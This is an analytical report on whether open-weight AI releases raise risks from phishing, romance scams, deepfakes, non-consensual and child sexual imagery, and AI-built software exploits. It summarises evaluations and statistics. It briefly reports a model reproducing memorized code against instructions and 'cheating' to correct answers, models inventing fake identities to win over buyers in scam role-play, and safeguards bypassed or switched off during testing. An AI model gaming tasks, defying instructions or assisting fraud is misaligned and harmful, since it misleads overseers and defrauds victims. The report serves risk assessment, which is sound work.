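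Even so, better-written phishing messages would probably add less than better handling of the people who respond. Applying Heiding and colleagues' middle case to some hypothetical improvements shows why.

| Change to the 2024 AI system | Expected profit per email |
|---|---|
| No change | $1.09 |
| The AI becomes free to run | $1.13 |
| Clicks rise from 54% to 60% | $1.29 |
| Twice as many clicks lead to payment | $2.81 |

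A cheaper model hardly matters, because 4 cents was already a small part of the cost. The most room for improvement is after the click, since more than 97% of the people who click still do not pay. A model that could keep them talking might be worth much more to a criminal than one that wrote a better first email.

### Long conversations

In romance-baiting scams, criminals befriend or court a victim for weeks and then steer them into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in these scams, many of them victims of trafficking. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff made first contact and built trust by text. Senior staff then took over to extract the money, which the interviewees considered too important to leave to AI.

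The researchers also ran a trial with 22 volunteers, who each chatted for a week with two partners. The volunteers believed both were human, but one was an AI agent built on the closed models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. At the end, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers and the human partners persuaded 18%.

The difference is about six people, and the partners recommended different apps. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so they were probably less persuasive than experienced scammers. Still, the result suggests that AI could take over much of the work, which might leave the senior staff as the bottleneck.

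Newer open-weight models can hold shorter conversations. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten models play a seller who offers free furniture but wants a delivery fee in advance. Each model also played four buyers, three fairly trusting and one who wanted to know who the seller was. The buyer paid in 737 of the 1,200 conversations.

| Model | Weights | Paid by trusting buyers (of 90) | Paid by suspicious buyer (of 30) |
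|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 90 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Open | 89 | 15 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | Open | 89 | 3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Open | 88 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 80 | 19 |
| Muse Spark Open | Open | 58 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | Closed | 90 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Closed | 78 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 25 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 0 | 0 |

With the trusting buyers, the small Qwen model did about as well as GLM-5.3, which supports the view that existing small models are good enough for easy targets. The models differed much more with the suspicious buyer. Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM often invented a name or phone number to win the buyer over, while Qwen usually did not. This may reflect willingness more than ability. Scammers also already buy false identities for their human workers.

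Squire warns against applying these success rates to real people. The buyers were AI models that wanted the furniture, and a model that plays a gullible buyer raises its own success rate as a seller. The costs are more informative. Four of the open-weight models cost less than half a cent for each $35 or $70 fee that a buyer paid. Scam insiders had told Gressel and colleagues that AI services still cost more than trafficked workers. Weeks of chat would cost more than Squire's short conversations, but cost now looks like a much weaker barrier.

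### The risk of an account ban

Self-hosting probably matters more for long scams than for single emails. A scammer whose provider closes their account in the middle of hundreds of conversations may lose weeks of work, but one whose emails have already gone out loses little.

So far, this risk has not kept criminals away from closed models. From late 2024 onwards, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 of the insiders about AI, and all reported using ChatGPT daily in their operations. The researchers also ran romance-baiting conversations through three widely used safety filters, which detected none of them, probably because friendly messages look harmless. Providers do catch some criminals by other means. According to Heiding and Lermen, OpenAI has reported disrupting more than forty malicious networks.

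Privacy may be a stronger reason to use open-weight models. The insiders had strict instructions to avoid Chinese models because their bosses feared government surveillance. Self-hosting would largely remove this objection, but older open-weight models already allow it. A new release might still make self-hosting more attractive by closing a gap in quality with ChatGPT.

### AI's share of reported losses

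The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its report on 2025. They accounted for $893 million in losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. That is about 4% of the $20.9 billion in total cybercrime losses given in Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Most of the AI-related losses came from investment scams. Chen and colleagues cite $10.3 million for phishing that involved language models.

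The FBI says the AI figures may be too low, and victims often can't tell whether a machine wrote to them. In an industry estimate cited in Chen and colleagues' review, 82.6% of phishing emails showed signs of AI, a far higher share than one would expect from the complaints. But the losses overstate AI's effect in one way, because some of these victims would have lost money to a scam even without AI. None of the figures separates open-weight from closed models.

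Chainalysis compared cryptocurrency scams with and without visible links to sellers of AI tools. Those with links took in an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for the others, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* reports that the scams with links generated about nine times as many transfers a day. AI may have helped these scams grow, but large gangs can also afford more tools of every kind.

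### What a delay could change

Delaying the release of a frontier model's weights would do almost nothing to stop well-written phishing emails, because criminals can keep using the models they already have. A delay could help if the new model were much better at researching targets or persuading wary ones. Criminals would then have to wait for that improvement, or use a closed model and risk a ban.

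Defenders would also find the head start harder to use against phishing than against software flaws, because no patch can stop employees from trusting a message that appears to come from their boss. Employees in the university trial already had annual security training and monthly phishing exercises, and 5% of them still entered data.

Defenders could use the time to build better filters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails in Heiding and colleagues' tests and raised no false alarms, but the tests included only 18 legitimate emails. The university in the larger trial delivered 30 million emails in 90 days, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would have wrongly flagged about 300,000 of them. Checks on payments may be more useful because they work no matter who wrote the message. One of Heiding and Lermen's volunteers, an 85-year-old retired doctor, had recently avoided losing money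 in a real scam because his bank declined the transaction.

Phishing alone is therefore a weak reason to delay release unless a developer has evidence that its model is much better at long conversations. The developer could test this before release by repeating Gressel and colleagues' week-long trial with the best existing open-weight model in place of the human partner.

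## Deepfakes

Most deepfakes come from specialised generators of images, voices or video. A language model that produces only text cannot imitate a finance director's face, but it can write the director's script, help automate hundreds of calls, or supply the words for a cloned voice during a live conversation. By early 2024, companies were already combining language models with voice generators for legitimate purposes. According to OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), an education firm was using OpenAI's voice generator with GPT-4 to answer pupils in real time. Some newer systems produce both text and other media. GPT-4o can generate sound, and xAI's chatbot Grok can generate images.

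Delaying an open-weight language model would therefore do little to limit deepfakes. The release of deepfake generators matters instead, and its effect depends on the kind of harm. Impersonation for fraud works only if the target believes it, but a sexual image can hurt the person it shows even when every viewer knows it is fake.

### Impersonation for fraud

In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about $25 million) after a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee had doubted the first message about a secret transaction, but the call was convincing. Hong Kong police thought the criminals had prepared the footage in advance from existing recordings, so the fraud probably didn't need an AI that could hold a conversation. The case shows how much criminals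 can steal with deepfakes, but it provides no evidence about open weights in particular because the public accounts do not identify the software.

Criminals were impersonating executives by phone and email long before they could clone a voice. By the time good open-weight voice models appeared, criminals could also buy voice cloning as a service. Fortune (2024) noted that several start-ups already sold it, some to the public, and that thousands of New Hampshire voters had just received automated calls imitating President Biden's voice. An open-weight generator removes the fee, the provider's records and any check that the speaker has consented. This helps a fraudster, but only a little if a commercial service doesn't check consent properly either.

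People are not good at noticing deepfakes. In *Warning: Humans Cannot Reliably Detect Speech Deepfakes*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) played recordings to 529 people, who recognised the fake ones 73% of the time. Showing them examples beforehand helped only slightly. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used newer voices in *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones*. Their listeners identified a cloned voice as artificial only about 60% of the time, and mistook a clone for the real speaker about 80% of the time. Diel and colleagues (2024) reviewed 56 papers and found that average accuracy was 62% for sound, 57% for video and 53% for still images, compared with 50% for guessing.

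Even the most encouraging of these figures would leave a large company vulnerable. If each employee has a 73% chance of recognising a fake voice and a fraudster calls five of them, the chance that at least one fails to recognise it is about 79%. Real employees may do worse than participants in an experiment, who know to listen for fakes, but they may also do better because they can ask the caller questions.

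These listeners already perform close to chance, so a more realistic voice could not fool many more of them. As with phishing, attackers have more to gain from keeping up a conversation with a suspicious person, which depends more on the language model than on the voice.

### Sexual imagery made without consent

Before 2022, people could make fake sexual images of real people with Photoshop, which took time and skill, or with early AI "nudification" tools, which had been spreading since 2017 but were awkward to use and often produced obvious fakes. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) traces the change to two releases in 2022. In April, OpenAI launched DALL-E 2, a closed image generator with filters on its training data, users' requests and the finished images. In August, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion with a licence and a content filter,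 but the company could not enforce the licence and users could simply switch the filter off.

DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion are useful to compare because they appeared only four months apart. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that DALL-E 2 was widely used to make sexual images of particular people. Variants of Stable Diffusion became the main tools for making them. Besides the missing filter and the free copies, open weights let users fine-tune the model on photographs of one person. The first victims were mostly celebrities, but fine-tuning soon put anyone with a few pictures online at risk.

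*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), from the Oxford Internet Institute, has the best count of these fine-tuned models. It uses the public records of every model variant tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site where people share image models. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of these variants, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. The researchers also hand-labelled 15,349 of the more popular variants of two model families, on Civitai and Hugging Face, to see which were meant to depict a real person. They did not generate any images, for ethical reasons.

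| Model family | First published | Variants examined | Made to depict a real person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 2022 | 10,991 | 810 (7%) |
| Flux | August 2024 | 4,358 | 1,271 (29%) |

About 96% of the people depicted were women. Some were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Makers reported needing as few as 20 photographs, and according to an online tutorial, training took 15 minutes on a consumer machine.

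These are counts of tools, and they leave out models that people share privately. Nobody knows how many images each download produced, and not all of the images would have been sexual. Makers tagged 14.5% of the Celebrity variants "sexy" and gave very few a more explicit tag, although Civitai's ban on suggestive pictures of real people gave them a reason to avoid such tags.

The study comes close to measuring the marginal effect of a single open release. Stable Diffusion had been available for two years when Black Forest Labs published Flux, but uploads of Celebrity variants to Civitai still jumped that month. By December, 44% of the Flux add-ons in the sample targeted real people. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the jump to Flux's better quality and cheaper fine-tuning. Uploads were already rising, and some makers probably only switched models, so the jump doesn't measure how much extra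 abuse Flux caused. But it strongly suggests that existing tools were not already good enough. This fits Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 finding of considerable marginal risk for intimate imagery.

### Images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, publishes the most regular figures on AI-generated images of such abuse. It confirmed 6,310 of these images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026).

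That comparison exaggerates the recent growth in still images, because 2025 was a low year for them. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* counts 15,036 images and videos across 2024 and 2025. Subtracting the 8,029 found in 2025 leaves about 7,000 for 2024, nearly all of them still images. Stills fell to about 4,500 in 2025, while videos rose from 13 to 3,443. The foundation's analysts believe offenders moved from pictures to video after developers published several open-weight video generators that year. The charity warns that its totals depend on where its staff look and what the public reports.

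The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open models the "tool of choice" for making child sexual abuse imagery, because they run on the offender's own computer with no moderation. Its evidence on open models comes from analysts' reading of offenders' forums, some of which ban members who try to use hosted services, for fear that a provider could trace them. Even a closed model with weak filters is therefore a poor substitute for these offenders.

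Children in the UK made 420 reports of fake sexual images of themselves to a removal service in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. The figures include images edited without AI.

### Grok and the limits of closed access

On 29 December 2025 the social network X added a feature that let users alter photographs of real people with its chatbot, Grok. Grok is a closed model run by the same company as X. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) describes how people flooded it with requests to undress women and children in photographs, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, separately estimated that Grok had publicly posted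 at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

CCDH's full estimate was higher because it also covered men and children. Its researchers took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that they used AI to help classify the sample and counted 12,995 images as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts the estimate for children at 23,000. That figure is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 18,500 to 27,500. Mistakes in judging age could put the estimate further off.

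Closed access did not prevent this. DALL-E 2 was closed too, but OpenAI had filtered its training data and blocked explicit requests, while xAI had deliberately allowed its video generator to make sexual content. Keeping a model closed gives a company the means to prevent abuse, but the company still has to use them. A company's record can also change quickly. In November 2025, a few weeks before the editing feature came out, Kamachee and colleagues found that Grok's video generator came up less in sexual discussions on Reddit, relative to ordinary ones, than the leading open-weight models did.

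X could respond because it controlled the feature. It limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January, Newswav reports. This took 16 days and a global outcry, and the separate Grok app reportedly went on producing such images. Still, Stability AI could not have imposed even these limits on copies of Stable Diffusion that people had already downloaded.

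Restricting open weights and fixing Grok could each still help, because Stable Diffusion and Grok seem to attract different people. Grok reached casual users who were already on X, required no skill, and published the results for them. The offenders the IWF describes want privacy and will go to a lot of trouble to get it. A casual user whose request is refused may well give up. Kamachee and colleagues make this argument about mitigations in general, since many people who make such images are teenagers with little technical skill. They compare it with online piracy, where one study found that removing links to pirated films and music from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%.

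The comparison is encouraging, but dozens of "nudifier" apps, built largely on modified open-weight models, now let unskilled users make fake nude images in minutes. Making one chatbot refuse these requests will discourage casual users much less if they can easily find an app that produces the images.

### Voice generators that developers withheld

In late 2022, OpenAI built Voice Engine, which can imitate a speaker from a 15-second recording. In 2023 the company used it for ChatGPT's preset voices, which were based on the voices of paid actors, and let a few partners clone other voices if the speakers agreed. In March 2024 it announced that it would not release the cloning feature widely, citing the risk of misuse in an election year. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) confirmed in June that this decision had not changed. More than a year after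 the announcement, BGR reported that only a few partners had access.

OpenAI's restriction on Voice Engine could not keep voice cloning from criminals, because start-ups were already selling it and open-weight tools were already available when OpenAI announced the model. Meta had withheld its speech generator, Voicebox, in June 2023 because of the risk of misuse, but by the end of that year the start-up Coqui had published the weights of XTTS, which imitates a voice from a few seconds of speech. Coqui shut down in early 2024, but people could still download the model. Voice Engine may have been more convincing than XTTS, but outsiders could not compare them.

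OpenAI's caution therefore probably made little difference to organised fraud, but it may have mattered more for bullying and pranks. Putting voice cloning in ChatGPT would have offered it to a huge number of people who would never have looked for a tool like XTTS, and what happened on X suggests that some of them would have abused it.

The delay was even shorter for image generation. Four months after OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2 with restrictions, Stability AI published a model that anyone could modify.

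### A head start with nothing to patch

As with phishing, a head start helps less against deepfakes than against software flaws, because no patch can remove people's trust in a familiar face or voice. Early access to a voice generator is also less useful, since a company could prepare almost as well with only a public warning.

Some banks identify customers by voice, a weakness that does resemble a software flaw because the bank can fix it. OpenAI put phasing out this practice first on its list of things that society should do. Once a bank has replaced the voice check, a cloned voice cannot pass the new one, no matter which model produced the clone. Several months' notice could therefore make a real difference.

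For payments, the simplest protection is to hang up and call the person back on a number already on file. At Arup, a call to the chief financial officer's usual number would probably have exposed the fraud. Like other checks on payments, calling back works however convincing the fake is. But companies could have adopted this check years ago, and those that have ignored it will not start using it because a model's release is delayed by a few months.

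OpenAI also wants faster progress on tracking where recordings come from, and it watermarks Voice Engine's audio. Someone who runs an open-weight generator can leave out a watermark, so audio without one may still be fake. Marking genuine recordings is more promising, because a broadcaster or company could prove that a video is its own. Neither kind of mark does much to help the victim of a sexual deepfake, who is harmed whether or not viewers believe it is real.

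Those victims need the images and the tools that make them to be removed, which depends largely on the law and on hosting sites. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. An Arkansas law of the same year lets the state sue developers of image generators that lack reasonable safeguards. The UK has made it illegal to adapt or distribute models designed to produce child abuse images. Staged release helps by giving legislators more time, but it usually provides only months, and legislation takes years.

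Hosting sites can act faster. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors and new regulations, Civitai banned models that imitate real people. Users saved more than 5,000 of them and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests. Even so, a ban makes the models harder to find. It might also need to stop only a few uploaders, since one user had uploaded 975 of the Celebrity variants in the Oxford study.

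Developers may be best placed to use a delay. By offering hosted access first, a company could see how people try to misuse a generator and change it before releasing the weights. Few seem to do this. Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports for ten popular families of open-weight video generators and found no mention of staged release.

Before releasing Stable Diffusion 2 in November 2022, Stability AI filtered sexual images out of its training data. Kamachee and colleagues later found 186 sexual variants of that version on Civitai and 37,075 of version 1. Most of the difference is because version 2 was unpopular for every purpose. Their ratios imply that it had only about 900 ordinary variants, compared with roughly 76,000 for version 1. Sexual variants of version 2 were still proportionally rarer, with one for every five ordinary variants instead of about one for every two. But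 people who disliked the filtered model could keep using the old one, and Stability AI appears to have dropped the filtering in its next major version. Filtering would probably help most in the first open-weight model to reach a new level of quality, when users have no unfiltered model to go back to.

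## Exploit development

Before 2026, AI models could already write phishing emails as well as professionals, but they rarely built a working exploit. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the strongest models of February 2026 could barely do so, even in simulations with most defences switched off. By the end of August, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and the open-weight GLM-5.3 could build working exploits.

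### From a flaw to an exploit

A flaw is a mistake in a program that lets someone misuse it. After finding one, an attacker usually writes a proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw on demand, often crashing the program. This shows that the flaw is real and an outsider can reach it, but a crash is rarely very useful to a criminal. An exploit must get past the protections of modern software to do something more, such as run the attacker's code or take a file.

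A good exploit also has to work nearly every time, because an attacker may get only one attempt. Cheng and colleagues describe a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from websites, for which the public exploits worked only some of the time. Mythos Preview built one that almost always worked. A human expert had considered the approach it used but dismissed it as too complex.

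Most crashes do not yield a zero-day. According to noze, the paper behind CyberGym, a test of whether models can reproduce known flaws, reports 759 crashes that manual review reduced to nine confirmed zero-days, or about one for every 84 crashes. Someone would still have to write an exploit for each of the nine.

### What attackers could do before

Fuzzers already found crashes in bulk, and free kits such as Metasploit supplied ready-made exploits for older flaws. Neither helped much with a newly patched flaw that had no public exploit. An attacker had to write an exploit, pay an expert to write one, or wait for someone else to publish one.

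Writing an exploit for an N-day, a flaw that is already publicly known, usually took weeks, even though a published fix shows attackers where to look. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit. It also mentions Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw whose public exploit took about two weeks, and the WannaCry ransomware, which struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft published a fix for the flaw it used.

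These figures are a rough baseline because they include days when nobody was working on an exploit. WannaCry is an especially poor guide, because its makers used a leaked exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed before the fix existed. But the record suggests that defenders typically had weeks to install an update, and that few people could have shortened that time.

Money was a smaller obstacle for anyone who could find an expert. At an assumed $100 an hour, two 40-hour weeks of work on an N-day would cost $8,000.

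### Exploits from published fixes

Xiao and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, tested Claude models on 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. The models received the published change and copies of the engine from before and after it, but had no internet access and saw none of Mozilla's confidential notes. The researchers then tested the models on 21 patches for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, which was harder because Microsoft does not publish the source code. Each model had three attempts at each stage.

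| Result | Claude Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox crashes (18 patches) | 11 | 14 |
| Firefox exploits | 2 | 8 |
| Windows crashes (21 patches) | 15 | 18 |
| Windows exploits | 0 | 8 |

The two models caused similar numbers of crashes, but Mythos Preview built four times as many Firefox exploits and was the only model to build any for Windows. It finished the first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. The Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each, a quarter of the assumed price of two weeks of an expert's time. The saving in time is much larger, and the attacker no longer has to find an expert.

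Xiao and colleagues did not have human experts attempt the same patches, so they could compare the models only with the historical record. They also switched off the safeguards on Anthropic's public models, which an ordinary customer could not do. The Firefox test used the engine alone, without the full browser's other protections. The Windows exploits gave an ordinary user full control, so an attacker would already need access to the machine.

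Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview caused crashes with 13 of these. Xiao and colleagues suggest that Microsoft may need to revise ratings that assume a human attacker. The crashes only weakly support this, since most crashes do not become exploits, but the model also built a full exploit for one of the flaws rated "unlikely".

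### GLM-5.3 against Firefox

The N-day study used a model that almost nobody outside Anthropic's vetted programme could access. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes the Epoch AI experiment that Lambert cited, which tested GLM-5.3 on the whole Firefox browser. The researchers targeted all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, using only information that was public when each version came out. GLM-5.3 built a working attack page for every version, and visitors did not have to click on anything. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and the limit was 48.

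Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. Before that, Epoch had spent most of a research budget of more than $100,000 on experiments and a realistic test environment. If a criminal had to pay $100,000 for the same preparation, six attacks would cost nearly $17,700 each. Attacking every weekly release for a year would bring the average down to about $2,900. Ament and colleagues meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but such a hacker couldn't afford the preparation. An organised gang could afford it and then sell the finished tools to others, as criminals already do with phishing kits.

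Six successes out of six is a strong result, but the sample is small. Even if the attacks were independent, the true success rate could be as low as about 54%. They were not fully independent, because the attacks on the most recent versions all relied on the same unpublished flaw as well as on a recent fix. Epoch reported that flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it in its 27 October release. Later attacks of this kind should be harder, though attackers could use another unpublished flaw instead.

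Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3 through commercial providers, including Z.ai, rather than running their own copy. They presented the work as a security exercise, and none of the providers' safeguards stopped them. A criminal could have got the same help if Z.ai had kept the weights private and run its service in the same way. Publishing the weights mattered mainly for attackers who wanted secrecy.

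### What faster exploits do to the patch gap

Speed matters more in developing an N-day exploit than in most other steps of an attack, because the exploit becomes less useful as users install the fix. In their Firefox sample, Xiao and colleagues found a median of 19 days between when a fix was published and when it was released. Mozilla has since moved from monthly updates to roughly weekly ones, and Chrome also updates weekly. The table shows how long an exploit would stay useful if the attacker started work as soon as the fix was public. The 14-day figure represents a human expert's development time, and the two-day figure is the time limit in Epoch's test.

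| Time until users have the fix | Days of use if the exploit takes 14 days | Days of use if it takes 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | None | 5 |
| 19 days | 5 | 17 |
| 90 days | 76 | 88 |

Installing updates weekly would leave the human expert no time to attack but would give the AI user five days. An organisation that takes three months to install updates was already exposed for 76 days, and AI adds only 12 more. In this simple case, the extra speed mostly hurts those who update promptly, because slow organisations were already at serious risk.

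Organisations that are slow to update their software still have reason to worry, because cheaper exploits could let attackers target many more flaws. Experts had time to write exploits for only a few of the flaws that companies fixed each month, so a hospital with old software might escape attack because nobody had written one for its programs. Xiao and colleagues expect medical devices and industrial control systems to become more exposed as the cost of each exploit falls.

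Programmes that give defenders early access to strong models add to this pressure, because attackers can study each fix that defenders make. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship. That is difficult for an open-source project, where outsiders can normally read every change, and the Windows results show that hiding the source code provides only partial protection. Xiao and colleagues recommend safer programming languages, which prevent whole classes of flaw, as a longer-term solution, but rewriting old software takes much longer than any staged release has lasted.

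### Test scores that seem to conflict

Z.ai's own figures make GLM-5.3 look stronger than most outside tests do. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios. But CyberGym only tests whether a model can trigger a crash, and the N-day study found that models with similar numbers of crashes could differ greatly in the number of exploits they built.

CyberGym has also become too easy to separate the best models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites sceptics who pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. According to a summary of that review on the website jc-aiwiki, Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on CyberGym, and most of its lead over earlier models came from tests of exploits and longer attacks. Two models can therefore tie on the easier tests and still differ in how much they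 could help an attacker.

ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, gives models 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, along with the fixes. A program then checks which of 16 abilities the models demonstrate. At the highest level, a model can run any code inside the engine, which is comparable to taking over a browser tab.

According to KrASIA, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Z.ai acknowledged that the model was weaker at the deeper stages. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the model's ability to develop exploits had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). But when Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic ran ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 succeeded in only 50 of 410 attempts (12%), and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%).

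The most likely explanation is that Z.ai's percentage gives partial credit and Anthropic's count does not. A model that achieves nearly nine of the 16 abilities on average would score about 54%, even if it rarely completed the exploit. Results also depend on whether attempts or flaws are counted. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview completed an exploit for 21 of the 41 flaws, or 51%, counting a flaw if any of six attempts succeeded. An attacker working in private can keep trying, so the per-flaw figure may better indicate what they could build.

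The gap between 50 and 56 successes could easily be due to chance. If the attempts were independent, the true difference could be from about 3 percentage points in GLM-5.3's favour to 6 in Mythos Preview's. CAISI reached a compatible conclusion on 17 September, calling GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. An AI-written summary in Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3* (2026) also reports that CAISI's tests supported Anthropic's findings.

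The security company Irregular ran a broader test of 13 simulated attacks, based partly on real incidents, that required a model to plan and complete several dependent stages. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once. Irregular had not seen an open-weight model do better, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

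Irregular also asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that researchers had deliberately added to open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had used code memorized from its training data. A model can find an added flaw by comparing the code with a memorized original, but this doesn't help with a company's private software. The model repeatedly reproduced memorized code even when the researchers told it not to.

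Memorization could also inflate scores on tests built from old flaws, including ExploitBench. It is a much less likely explanation for the results of the two patch studies, because the Windows flaws dated from after the models' training data ended and Epoch attacked versions of Firefox released after GLM-5.3.

### A $20 attack on Chrome and a $100,000 failure

Reported results differ most on Chrome. According to Le Fil IA, Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 Flash, a lighter version of GLM-5.3, built a reliable attack on the browser for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Epoch spent about $100,000 trying to compromise Chrome with GLM-5.3 and failed.

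The gap is too large to be explained by different ways of counting costs. Even if the $20.40 covers one successful run and leaves out the failures, and Flash succeeded as rarely as GLM-5.3 did on ExploitBench, a success would cost about $167 on average, still a tiny fraction of what Epoch spent. The two teams must have set different tasks, or one found a far better way to use the model.

Three details would settle the matter.

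| Detail | Epoch's test | Anthropic's reported attack |
|---|---|---|
| Version of Chrome | Not established for the failed attempts | Not established |
| Settings | An attack comparable to the one on the full Firefox browser | Not established |
| Starting information | Firefox tests used only information public at release; Chrome attempts were similar | Not established |

The $20.40 is not a price for breaking into an up-to-date copy of Chrome. An older version would have flaws that Google had since repaired. "Chrome" could also mean the JavaScript engine alone, as on ExploitBench, where complete success still leaves the attacker inside one tab. A model that starts with a known flaw and a working crash also has much less to do than one that has to choose among recent fixes.

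Epoch's failure does not prove that Chrome is safe from open-weight models, since Ament and colleagues say that better instructions or a stronger model might have succeeded. But the same team, using the same model and a similar budget, got into another browser six times and never got into Chrome. This suggests that how well a program is defended still matters a great deal.

The settings affect results in other tests too. ExploitGym, a set of 898 repaired flaws compiled by several universities and research institutes, normally runs with important protections switched off and a two-hour limit. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 tasks, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.6. Including attacks that used a different flaw raises the totals to 226 and 36. These higher totals are more relevant to the danger because a criminal could use any flaw that works, but the missing protections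 make exploitation easier than it would be in real life.

### Better software around the model

A model needs other software, called a harness, to run its commands, show it the results and keep it working towards a goal. In *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, the security researcher Iozzo found that open-weight models trailed Anthropic's Opus on harder targets, but that a good harness closed most of the gap. If this is generally true, attackers can get more from an open-weight model than its published scores suggest. A harness is also easy to copy once someone has built it.

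Iozzo tested the search for flaws, though, and the evidence is weaker for building exploits. Apart from Mythos Preview, only one model on the ExploitBench scoreboard had completed any exploits when Cheng and colleagues wrote in May. That model completed two of the 41, and only with a proprietary harness, while Mythos Preview completed 21 with the standard one. The proprietary harness evidently helped, but it didn't come close to making up for the weaker model.

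Further training may matter more. Iozzo found that GLM-5.1 matched Opus on every target, while GLM-5, which has the same base model, was less successful. GLM-5.3 also shares a base model with GLM-5.2, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), but its ExploitBench score is more than twice GLM-5.2's.

Better harnesses also affect the marginal risk of releasing a new model. If a new harness made GLM-5.2 nearly as good as GLM-5.3, attackers would gain less from the release of GLM-5.3 than the models' scores suggest. But open-weight models as a whole would be more dangerous, because the older model would have become more useful without any new release. Evaluators should therefore compare old and new models using the same strong harness.

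### What remains after the exploit

As Lambert noted of Epoch's web page, an attacker with a working exploit still has to get it to the victims. The attacker must also avoid detection. Once a Firefox user visited the page, the attacker could steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites, but would still have to turn these into money. An attacker using one of the Windows exploits from the N-day study would first need another way into the machine.

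Irregular's simulations covered some of these later stages, including moving between machines and collecting data. GLM-5.3 completed three scenarios, which shows that it can sometimes carry an attack through to the end, but it never completed the other ten. The later stages seem to limit this model more than developing the exploit does, at least against targets like Firefox.

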